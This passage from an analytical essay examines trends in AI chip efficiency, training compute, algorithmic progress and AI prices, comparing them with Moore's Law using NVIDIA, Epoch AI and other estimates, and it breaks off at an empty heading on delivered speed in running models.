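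NVIDIA says that models run in NVFP4 are nearly as accurate as those run in FP8, often with a difference of less than about 1%. NVIDIA engineers Tirumala and Wong (2024) had earlier given a more informal demonstration, showing two pictures of a rabbit, one generated in FP16 and the other in FP4. A single example chosen by the manufacturer is weak evidence, and the accuracy figure also comes from NVIDIA.

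Training a model in four bits is harder than running a finished one in four bits, because training makes many small changes to the weights, and rounding can erase them. In 2025 NVIDIA researchers reported training a language model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), mostly in NVFP4. Its test results were close to those of a version trained in FP8. This is good evidence that four-bit training can work for a model of that size. But they had to keep some layers in longer formats, so a training run cannot use the chip's FP4 speed throughout.

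Shorter numbers also help when the chip is waiting for data. NVIDIA reports that NVFP4 uses about 1.8 times less memory than FP8 and up to 3.5 times less than FP16, which matches the ratios of 8 and 16 bits to 4.5. To generate text for one user, a chip has to read all of a language model's weights for every token, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. Bandwidth rose about 11-fold between the P100 and the B200, from 732 billion to 8 trillion bytes per second. Together with numbers about 3.5 times shorter, this allows text generation to run up to 39 times as fast, which is still far below a thousandfold gain. More than a third of the doublings in that 39-fold gain came from the shorter format.

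### The limits of shorter formats

Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and only two more remain before numbers have a single bit. A 2-bit number has four possible values and a 1-bit number has two. NVIDIA's chips took 12 years to go from 32 bits to 4, an average of four years per halving. At that pace, they would reach one bit in 2032, if models could still work with 1-bit numbers.

Dally does not regard one bit as a strict limit. He said in the lecture that chips could go well below four bits, and that arithmetic coding, which gives common symbols very short codes, can store symbols in less than one bit each on average. That would reduce the data a chip has to store and move, but the chip would normally have to decode the numbers before multiplying them. Arithmetic coding would therefore improve memory use more than the peak speeds in Huang's comparison.

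Dally also thinks number formats could be made more accurate without using more bits. In a logarithmic format, each value is a fixed percentage larger than the one before. With four bits, the largest rounding error is 9%, compared with 13% for a floating-point format and 33% for whole numbers. Multiplication becomes simpler because it only requires adding logarithms, but addition becomes harder. Dally says logarithmic formats have not caught on because floating-point numbers are almost as good. He accepts that the easiest savings are gone, and expects the step after FP4 to be harder than the move from FP32 to FP16.

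Del Sozzo and colleagues add that converting a model to shorter numbers takes extra computation, and that the conversion methods often suit only one kind of data. The benefit therefore depends increasingly on the model and the task.

### Gains that can be repeated and gains that cannot

Moore predicted the slowdown of 1975 by asking which sources of growth could continue. The same question can be put to Dally's list:

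| Source | Dally's factor, 2012 to 2024 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 32 | Two halvings, from four bits to one |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | About 12%, even if all overhead disappeared |
| Sparsity support | 2 | More only if models work with more zeros |
| Manufacturing | 3 | Repeatable, but slow |
| Second die | 2 | Repeatable, but needs more silicon and power |

Complex instructions offer the least room for further gains. Designers gained a factor of 12.5 by spreading a large fixed overhead over more arithmetic, but that overhead is now small. Dally puts it at about 11% in current GPUs. If that is a share of total energy, removing all of it would raise efficiency by only about 12% (1/0.89 ≈ 1.12).

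Number formats, complex instructions and sparsity support together account for nearly 80% of the doublings in Dally's breakdown. In Moore's 1975 analysis, the cleverness that engineers had nearly used up accounted for 42%. By this measure, the growth in AI chips has depended much more heavily than the growth Moore analyzed on gains that designers can make only once or a few more times.

Manufacturing can continue to improve, but a factor of 3 in 12 years is one doubling every 7.6 years. Dally says in NUS (2026), the university's report on his lecture, that NVIDIA is getting diminishing returns from manufacturing and increasingly relies on chip design. Companies can also make each product faster by continuing to add dies and power, but this does not by itself provide more computing per watt or per square millimetre of silicon.

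A series of one-time gains can still produce a steady trend if designers keep finding new ones. NVIDIA added FP16 support in 2016, tensor cores in 2017, sparsity support in 2020, FP8 in 2022 and FP4 in 2024. Semiconductor roadmaps could schedule reductions in line width years ahead because the kind of improvement was already known, but gains that depend on new ideas can't be scheduled this way. For this reason, Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that recent rates will continue, and they name shorter number formats and paired dies as sources that may soon bring diminishing returns.

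Dally is more optimistic, and his research group has built hardware that shows some room for further efficiency gains. Its experimental 5-nanometre chip performed 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt on 4-bit data in which half the values were zero. The B200's headline figures work out to about 17 trillion. But the experimental chip covers only 0.15 square millimetres and reached that efficiency at its lowest voltage, where circuits run slowly. A product built the same way would need much more silicon to match the B200's speed.

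In 2024 Dally estimated that better sparsity, number formats and data movement could make AI hardware ten times as efficient as it was then. That is 3.3 doublings, compared with more than ten in the previous 12 years. At the earlier pace, NVIDIA would achieve the whole gain in about four years.

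## 2018 to 2026: doubling times for training compute, algorithms and AI prices

Huang's Law describes improvements in individual chips. AI developers can also buy more chips, run them for longer and find training methods that need less arithmetic. Since 2018, researchers have estimated doubling times for these trends, usually comparing them with Moore's Law.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the training compute of well-known AI models, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations used to train each one. Training compute had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program. The fitted doubling time was 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's Law, would have given only a sevenfold increase. The article's first version, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in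 training for headline AI results*, used an 18-month doubling time for Moore's Law and got a 12-fold increase.

For most models, OpenAI counted the operations needed to process one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. For the rest, it multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. Both methods give about 5 × 10^17 operations for AlexNet.

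From 1959 to 2012, by contrast, training compute had doubled about every two years. OpenAI attributed the later surge mainly to researchers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them, and expected that cost would eventually limit it. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that the limit was close. OpenAI's own figures support this. The company estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost a few million dollars and that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. If performance per dollar rose by 40% a year and training compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, the cost of hardware for the largest run would rise from $5 million to $1 trillion within six years.

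Growth did slow, and no model exceeded AlphaGo Zero's training compute until 2021. Epoch AI's 2024 revision of the trend, *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, left out AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master because most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them made growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, says the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Extending the 3.4-month doubling from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4's release in July 2025 would have predicted a run about 50,000 times larger than Grok 4's. OpenAI had warned that the past trend could not show how long the growth would last.

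### What training compute is made of

Training compute is the product of four quantities:

training compute = spending × performance per dollar × running time × utilisation

Spending here means the price of the chips that a training run uses. Suppose a company buys $1 billion of chips that provide 21 billion FLOP/s per dollar, like the A100 at its release price. Their combined peak speed is 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If they run for 90 days at 40% of that speed, they perform about 6.5 × 10^25 operations.

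Published training costs usually include only the share of the chips' working life that a run uses, so they rise with both the value of the chips and the length of the run. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and running time 1.4-fold. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 2.5-fold annual growth in the value of the chips.

| Part | Growth per year | Doubling time | Share of doublings |
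|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 2.5 times | 9 months | 52% |
| Performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 1.7 years | 23% |
| Running time | 1.4 times | 2.1 years | 19% |
| Utilisation | 1.1 times | 7.3 years | 5% |
| Product | 5.7 times | 4.8 months | 100% |

The product is above the measured fivefold growth but within Epoch AI's range of four to six times. The product and the measured growth are unlikely to match exactly, because the factors cover different periods and the utilisation figure is based on only 22 models.

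Epoch AI has also broken down the growth in training compute since 2018 using chip counts instead of dollars. The number of chips in a training run grew 1.69-fold a year, running time grew 1.53-fold, and the speed of each chip grew 1.41-fold, which matches the pace of Moore's Law. Most of the growth came from using more chips for longer.

Companies have to fund higher spending again every year, but a more efficient design stays efficient when budgets stop growing, and other companies can buy or copy it. If spending and running time stopped growing but performance per dollar kept improving at its current rate, training compute would double every 1.7 years instead of every 5.2 months.

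Growth in spending can also speed up or slow down quickly. In June 2024, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put the growth in training costs at two- to threefold a year; it now puts it at 3.5-fold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate of almost $10 billion for Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. But if costs grew 3.5-fold a year for a decade, a $100 million training run would become a $28 trillion one.

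Running time and utilisation have firmer limits. A very long run does worse than one that starts later with better chips and methods, and Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about nine months. It expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers bought chips faster. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so a developer that starts at 33% can at most triple it.

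### Algorithmic efficiency

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown tracked the least compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. It fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Hardware gains that doubled every two years would have reached 11-fold over the same period. Multiplied together, the two gains come to nearly 500-fold. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a faster rate for image classification, with the compute needed halving every nine months.

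Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate for language models in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They found that the compute needed for a given result had halved about every eight months, which amounts to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

Later estimates vary widely. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four of them, focusing mainly on the compute needed to run a finished model. Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, reviewed the evidence and gave a personal best guess for all training, including the later stages that teach a model to reason. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined how quickly the compute needed to match existing models fell. Its preferred method gave a 16- to 60-fold reduction a year, and its author's overall guess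 was 20-fold.

| Estimate | Annual gain | Range | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 1.5 to 7.5 | 9 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | about 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | 8 months |
| Ho | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 3.6 months |
| MIRI | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 2.8 months |

(The range for Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues comes from a later recalculation with more data.)

The estimates differ partly because few models have both a known training compute and comparable test scores. In an extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Treated as a trend, that would be a fivefold gain every month, or 244 million-fold a year.

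The statistical models also depend on doubtful assumptions. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one date. Ho now accepts a criticism by the economist Parker Whitfill that this could seriously bias the result, and that true growth is perhaps as much as nine times slower than estimated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated a fourfold annual gain from Meta's Llama 2 models, but its range runs from one, which would mean no progress, to ten.

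The source of the algorithmic gains is also unclear. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared model designs and training datasets from 2019 to 2025 and found that better data accounted for most of the improvement. An "algorithmic" trend may therefore largely reflect improvements in how developers select and clean text.

### When the gain depends on scale

A more basic problem is that one invention can save more compute in a large training run than in a small one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by trying to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain. They removed modern components from a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Multiplied together, the separate gains predicted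 a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, the older type of language network, but the actual advantage was 7.9-fold.

They then trained both types of network at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolated to the size of training runs in 2023, the combined gain from all the changes was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounted for 88% of the doublings.

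At small scale, the gain over the whole period could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's Law gives in ten years. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger modern models appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but only has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers.

The evidence for this is still limited, because even the largest experiments used at most about 10^18 operations. Ho notes that the conclusion requires extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. But if the conclusion is right, some of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress comes from growth in training compute. A forecaster who multiplies the two trends would count that part twice, and a halt in spending would slow both trends.

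### The price of a fixed level of performance

In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared falling AI prices to Moore's Law and called the effect "unbelievably stronger", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI boss suggests there's the equivalent of Moore's law for AI*. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the decline from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated what each model would charge to complete a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), using the cheapest price on offer. They then fitted:

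log(price) = a + b × score + c × time

The equation puts the score on a scale that stretches out differences near 0 and 100%. The coefficient c measures how fast the price falls at a fixed score. For models that offered the best score for their price, the price fell about fivefold a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and nearly 12-fold a year on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The paper summarises its results as a five- to tenfold fall in price a year.

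Chips explain only a small part of this. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the computing. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treated the slower price fall among open-weight models as technical progress, and the difference from the overall fall as the effect of competition on profit margins. They then divided out a 30% annual fall in hardware costs:

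| Part of the annual price fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Hardware | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Algorithms and everything else | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| Total | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

Hardware accounts for about 21% of the halvings in price on GPQA Diamond and 15% on AIME. A seller can also cut prices without any change in the chips' operations per joule, by accepting a lower margin or offering a smaller model that scores just as well. A forecaster who treats a tenfold price fall over one year as a tenfold gain in chip efficiency would overestimate the gain by a factor of about seven.

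*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* sets the threefold gain from algorithms beside the eight-month halving and a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The figures are similar, but the threefold gain only weakly confirms the estimates for training, because the price study measures the cost of running models, whereas the eight-month figure measures the cost of training them. The threefold gain also depends on which models the study includes. For all open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, including those that were poor value, the hardware-adjusted price rose slightly.

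Prices also fall at very different rates depending on the level of performance. In the same study, the price of achieving scores in the highest range on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the price for the lowest range fell 1.7-fold. Epoch AI's estimates range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. *The Price of Progress* attributes its lower figures partly to counting the extra text that reasoning models generate, which raises the cost of an answer even when each token is cheap.

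Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model through these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a better score takes 100 times as much computing, the better score costs ten times as much as the old one.

### A model of repeated efficiency doublings

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, a paper from March 2026, connects these trends to Moore's Law in a single equation. It starts from the finding that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls predictably as training compute rises:

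loss = floor + K × C^(−κ)

C is training compute, K is a constant and the floor is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Lu uses κ = 0.063, so doubling the compute removes only about 4% of the loss above the floor.

Lu interprets C as "logical compute", the work a standard model would need if it used all its parameters and a single number format. Shorter number formats, better software and designs that skip part of the work count as ways to deliver the same logical compute with less energy. Efficiency is logical compute per joule, so it covers the whole system, not just the chip.

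The model assumes that efficiency doubles β times a year and that the annual energy budget never changes. It adds up the compute from every year, starting with a stock equal to one year's supply. After t years, the share of the excess loss that remains is:

X(t) = (1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β ln 2))^(−κ)

The part inside the outer brackets is the growth in total compute. A doubling every two years, which Lu calls Moore-like, means β = 0.5. Hernandez and Brown's 16 months means β = 0.75. After ten years the equation gives:

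| Efficiency doubles | Total compute | Excess loss remaining | Years to halve excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 11 times | 86% | about 60,000 |
| Every two years | 90 times | 75% | 29 |
| Every 16 months | 347 times | 69% | 20 |

At a Moore-like rate, a decade of work removes a quarter of the excess loss. Halving it takes about 60,000 times as much compute, which is practically impossible on a fixed budget without efficiency gains. The table supports Lu's claim that continued progress on such a budget requires repeated doublings of efficiency.

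The fixed budget is also the model's least realistic assumption. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, mostly through higher spending, and at that rate a 60,000-fold increase takes less than seven years. Efficiency doublings become essential only when developers can no longer raise their budgets quickly. Adding up compute across years is also unrealistic, because developers usually train a new model instead of continuing one run for a decade. If each model uses only one year's budget, 80% of the excess loss remains after ten years of efficiency gains at a Moore-like rate, and all of it remains without those gains.

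Lu does not claim to know the right value of β. Lu also calculates β = 4.1 from a 280-fold fall over two years in the price of a fixed level of performance, but warns that this is not comparable with the 16-month figure. A β of 4.1 sustained for ten years would mean a gain of about two trillion-fold.

### Testing the comparison with Moore's Law

Whether a trend resembles Moore's Law depends on whether it tracks the same quantity throughout, whether its cause can be repeated and whether anyone uses it to plan.

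| Trend | Measured thing fixed? | Cause repeatable? | Anyone planning by it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1975 to 2016 | Mostly | Yes, at rising cost | Yes, through roadmaps |
| Training compute | Mostly | Only while budgets grow | Companies plan their own capacity |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Only for one target and starting point | Unknown | No shared schedule |
| Price of fixed performance | The score is, but not the model or margin | Partly | No shared schedule |
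| Lu's efficiency | By definition, but nobody has measured it | Partly | No accepted rate |

Of these trends, training compute comes closest to Moore's Law. It is a count of operations, although OpenAI counted each one equally regardless of number format, so a switch to shorter numbers can raise the total. Companies also have to plan for it, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, by Epoch AI's estimate. But they do not have to keep to a common rate. According to an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. That choice did not stop its competitors from training larger models, whereas a chipmaker's supplier that fell behind the roadmap could delay a whole generation of chips.

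Price falls have causes of both kinds. Better chips and methods can keep reducing costs, but competition can remove a profit margin only once.

Algorithmic efficiency matters more to forecasters than to planners. Tadepalli modelled whether AI research could accelerate itself with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers. Research accelerated itself in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of efficiency growth vary too widely to show which of these rates is closer to the truth.

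## 2022 to 2026: measured rates of improvement in AI chips

Chips are easier to measure than algorithms because manufacturers publish the speed, memory and rated power of each chip. But published doubling times range from 1.3 to 2.3 years for speed and from 1.6 to 3 years for energy efficiency. The studies rely on much the same data sheets, so most of the disagreement comes from which chips and circuits the researchers counted.

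### The main datasets

In 2022 Epoch AI merged two older collections into a list of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Across these GPUs, FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval: 2.24 to 2.72 years). Earlier estimates of the doubling time for GPUs ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years.

Even within this list, the measured rate depended on which chips were counted. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.07 years among 26 GPUs that researchers had used for machine learning, but every 2.95 years among the 57 that offered the best value in some month. Epoch AI suspected that laboratories had moved towards better GPUs as they spent more, which would shorten the doubling time for machine-learning GPUs even if chips were not improving faster. It recommended a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

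Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covered 47 chips, including Google's TPUs, that researchers commonly used in machine-learning experiments between 2010 and 2023. FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years and energy efficiency every 3 years. Because efficiency is speed divided by power, these rates imply that power doubled about every ten years. The study measured the gains from tensor cores and number formats with fewer bits separately. On average, a chip's tensor cores ran FP16 about eight times as fast as its ordinary cores ran FP32, but only eight chips had figures for this comparison, too few for a trend line.

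By 2024 the list had grown to over 170 chips. Rahman used it to estimate that 16-bit speed without tensor cores grew 36% a year, and Epoch AI used it to estimate that the energy efficiency of leading chips with tensor cores grew 40% a year. These rates have changed little since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives 19 November 2026 as the date of the list's latest update, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives roughly 40% a year for energy efficiency.

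Del Sozzo and colleagues studied only NVIDIA's datacentre GPUs, 102 of them from 2007 to 2025. For each number format, they used the speed of the chip's fastest circuits, which were ordinary cores in older GPUs and tensor cores in newer ones. They fitted trends to all 102 GPUs and, separately, to the best GPU of each year.

The newest series, which Epoch AI published in 2026, weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. The table shows doubling times in years.

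| Dataset | Chips and format | Speed | Energy efficiency | Performance per dollar | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, FP32 | 2.3 | | 2.5 | |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 47 AI chips, FP32 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 4 |
| Rahman and Epoch AI, 2024 | Over 170 AI chips, FP16 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, all | 102 NVIDIA GPUs, FP16 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
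| Del Sozzo and colleagues, top | Best NVIDIA GPU of each year, FP16 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, bit-operations | | | 1.7 | |

(The 2.6 for performance per dollar in 2024 comes from the 30% annual growth that Del Sozzo and colleagues quote from Epoch AI's data.)

The best GPUs gained speed faster than the full set of 102 GPUs, but their efficiency improved at about the same rate. Their speed per watt doubled every 1.57 years, in line with the ratio rule. Across the full set, speed doubled every 1.43 years and power every 15 years, which by the same rule means that speed per watt doubled every 1.58 years. Power grew slowly across the full set partly because a standard plug-in card can receive at most about 300 watts without specialised power supplies or cabling, and 60 of the 102 GPUs are rated at 200 to 300 watts. Prices rose by 23% a year for the best GPUs,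 compared with 15% for the full set, so performance per dollar grew slightly more slowly for the best GPUs.

Memory improved more slowly than speed in every study that measured both. Across all 102 GPUs, memory capacity doubled every 3.3 years and bandwidth every 3.4. The largest step came in 2016, when NVIDIA adopted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a much wider connection to the processor than ordinary graphics memory. The P100 could move 732 billion bytes per second, up from 333 billion for the best GPU of the previous design.

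The gap between FP16 speed and memory bandwidth widened until 2022, mostly because of tensor cores. The P100 could perform about 26 FP16 operations for each byte it read from memory, the A100 about 190 and the H100 about 300. Since 2022, speed and bandwidth have grown at about the same pace, and the B200 performs about 280 operations per byte.

### How one jump changes a trend

Rahman found growth of 36% a year, while Del Sozzo and colleagues found 62% for FP16. These rates look incompatible, since over ten years the first gives about 22-fold growth and the second about 127-fold.

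Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the difference to Epoch AI's list, which includes many chips that few companies use and separates tensor cores from ordinary ones. They argue that the two kinds of core belong in a single trend because they share the limited space on a chip. NVIDIA's B300 of 2025, for example, has very few FP64 circuits, which leaves more room for tensor cores.

Their FP16 series also changes what it measures partway through. It uses FP32 speeds for the years before 2016, because NVIDIA's GPUs had no FP16 circuits then. It switches to FP16 in 2016 and to tensor cores in 2017, and the two changes together raised speed roughly tenfold.

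A simple calculation shows how much such a jump can add to a fitted growth rate. Suppose that chips appear at an even pace over T years and that speed grows steadily except for one jump, after a share p of the period has passed. The jump raises the slope of the fitted line by:

added slope = 6 × p × (1 − p) × ln(jump) / T

An eightfold jump halfway through 18 years adds 0.173 to the slope of 0.307 from steady growth of 36% a year. The total of 0.481 corresponds to growth of 62% a year, the same as the measured rate.

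The match is partly luck, since NVIDIA made the change in stages and did not release GPUs at an even pace. The same calculation is less accurate for FP32, where tensor cores arrived in 2020 and brought a roughly fivefold gain. It raises Epoch AI's 28% a year to about 43%, but Del Sozzo and colleagues found 51%. Pooling the two kinds of core therefore explains most of the disagreement, and the choice of chips probably explains much of the rest.

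Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The 62% rate is how quickly the chips that most AI companies bought became faster, including the jump from tensor cores. The 36% rate is closer to the pace of improvement between jumps of that kind.

### The effect of choosing chips

A dataset limited to NVIDIA leaves out AMD, which was catching up. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that in 2017, NVIDIA's best GPU was 5.1 times as fast in FP16 as AMD's best, which had no tensor cores. In 2025, AMD's best was 1.12 times as fast as NVIDIA's. Over the eight years, AMD's speed therefore grew by a factor 5.7 times as large as NVIDIA's, so a trend fitted to AMD alone would be much steeper.

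A study by Baily and colleagues, discussed by Del Sozzo and colleagues, combined GPUs for laptops, desktops and datacentres and counted only their ordinary cores. It found that the price of computing fell by about 24% a year, because speed grew by 23% and GPU prices fell by 1%. These figures add up exactly only if they are logarithmic rates, in which case performance per dollar grew by 27% a year and doubled every 2.9 years. That may be a reasonable estimate for GPUs in general, but AI developers do most of their arithmetic on tensor cores in datacentre chips.

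Prices are the weakest data in all of these studies. Large customers negotiate discounts privately, and NVIDIA usually does not announce retail prices for its best datacentre GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues could not find usable prices for about a third of their GPUs and left those GPUs out of the per-dollar trends. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI estimated prices for chips without a clear release price from cloud rental prices, assuming the provider kept a 40% profit margin.

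Adjusting for inflation makes a smaller difference. Epoch AI's 2026 series grows by 49% a year with the adjustment and 45% without it. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust for inflation, and a similar adjustment would raise their 41% annual growth in FP16 speed per dollar to about 45%.

### What buyers got for a dollar

Most datasets count each model of chip once, whether it sold a thousand units or a million. Epoch AI's 2026 series instead divides the total performance of the chips sold in each quarter by the total amount that buyers spent on them:

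performance per dollar = Σ (bit-operations per second × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

This equals the average of each chip's performance per dollar, weighted by its share of spending. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, buyers spent 53% of the total on the GB300 and 26% on the GB200, both of which combine NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs with its own CPUs. The GB300 provided 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, the GB200 1.76 times, and all the other chips together about 3.0 times. The weighted average is 2.32 times.

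Epoch AI's sales figures give these averages for selected quarters:

| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| First of 2023 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Second of 2024 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Last of 2024 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Second of 2025 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Last of 2025 | 79% | 2.32 |

The average barely rose until mid-2024 because buyers mostly kept buying the same chip, the H100, which accounted for about half of spending in early 2023 and 70% by mid-2024. The H100 was also only modestly better value than its predecessor, the A100, offering 27% more performance per dollar in early 2023 by Epoch AI's prices. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, likewise judged the improvement poor once they counted the total cost of ownership, which includes running costs, because NVIDIA had raised the price so much.

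The average can also change without any chip improving. In early 2025, buyers spent 11% of their total spending on the H20, which NVIDIA designed mainly for export under US restrictions and which gave about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Without the H20, the average that quarter would have been 9% higher. H20 sales had almost stopped by the third quarter, which accounts for part of the average's rise that year.

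Until recently, Google and Amazon did not sell their chips, so Epoch AI prices them at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, based on estimated component costs plus the partner's profit margin. An NVIDIA customer also pays NVIDIA's much larger margin. The comparison therefore makes Google's TPU v6e look almost six times as good value as the H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 more than four times. The prices are right for Google and Amazon themselves, but an outside buyer would probably pay more.

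Refitting the line to Epoch AI's quarterly table without these two chips lowers the growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year.

The growth rate depends just as much on the choice of number format. The GB300 scores high because of its FP4 speed. In FP8 it is no faster than the GB200 and costs more, so it is worse value for a buyer who uses only FP8. Scoring the GB300 by its FP8 speed also lowers the growth rate to about 40%, and making both changes lowers it to about 30%.

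This last result falls outside Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI calculated the interval by resampling the 12 quarters, which captures scatter around the line but not uncertainty about prices or number formats. The 12 quarters also contain only one large change of generation, so they can't show how much the gain varies from one generation to the next.

A comparison over a longer period gives some support to the higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 delivers about 37 times the P100's performance per dollar, which is also an improvement of 49% a year over nine years. But the P100 had no tensor cores, so this comparison includes the one-time gain from adding them.

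### Energy efficiency since 2020

The latest NVIDIA GPUs have fallen behind the 40% annual improvement in energy efficiency that Epoch AI reports. The table shows FP16 tensor speed per watt of rated power:

| GPU | Year | Trillion FLOP/s per watt | A100's efficiency growing 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.25 | 3.0 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2.05 | 4.2 |

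The H100 almost matched the trend of 40% improvement a year, while the B200 reached about three-quarters of the efficiency it predicted and the B300 about half. The B300 is less efficient in FP16 than the B200 because NVIDIA raised its rated power without raising its FP16 speed. NVIDIA used the extra power and silicon for FP4, where the B300 is about 40% more efficient. The trend may still hold for the industry's most efficient chips, since Epoch AI credited Meta's MTIA with 2.1 trillion FLOP/s per watt in 2024, but four NVIDIA GPUs don't show it after 2022.

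Improvements in chip efficiency affect only part of a datacentre's electricity use. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use about 40% of the power in AI datacentres, and other equipment and cooling use the rest. If GPUs halved their energy per operation and everything else used as much as before, the same work would need only about 20% less electricity.

### Delivered speed in training

NVIDIA calculates a chip's peak speed at the boost clock, a high clock frequency that the chip can sustain only for a limited time before it gets too hot. A workload's utilisation is the share of peak speed it achieves. Epoch AI's 2023 study gives utilisation as 20 to 70% for training AI models and 5 to 20% for common supercomputing tasks.

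Utilisation can rise a great deal after a chip goes on sale. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) measured how fast H100s could train a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters). The chips reached 34% of their 16-bit peak in January 2024 and 54% by December. Better software had made training about 57% faster on the same chips, a gain that a trend based on data sheets would miss.

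The same tests show how much of a shorter format's benefit reaches the user. FP8 doubles the H100's peak speed, but utilisation in FP8 was only 39.5% in December 2024:

| Format | Peak speed, trillion FLOP/s | Utilisation | Delivered speed, trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 990 | 54% | 535 |
| FP8 | 1,980 | 39.5% | 782 |

Switching to FP8 therefore made training about 1.5 times as fast, not twice as fast.

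New chips can take a long time to deliver their peak performance in practice. SemiAnalysis calculated that the GB200 had to be 1.6 times as fast as the H100 to match the H100's total cost per unit of work. In August 2025, it reported that nobody was yet using the GB200 for the largest training runs, because of reliability problems and immature software. Buyers had spent about $44 billion on the GB200 by the end of June 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. They could use the chips for other work, but the spending-weighted series counts the chips at peak performance from the day of sale.

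### Delivered speed in running models

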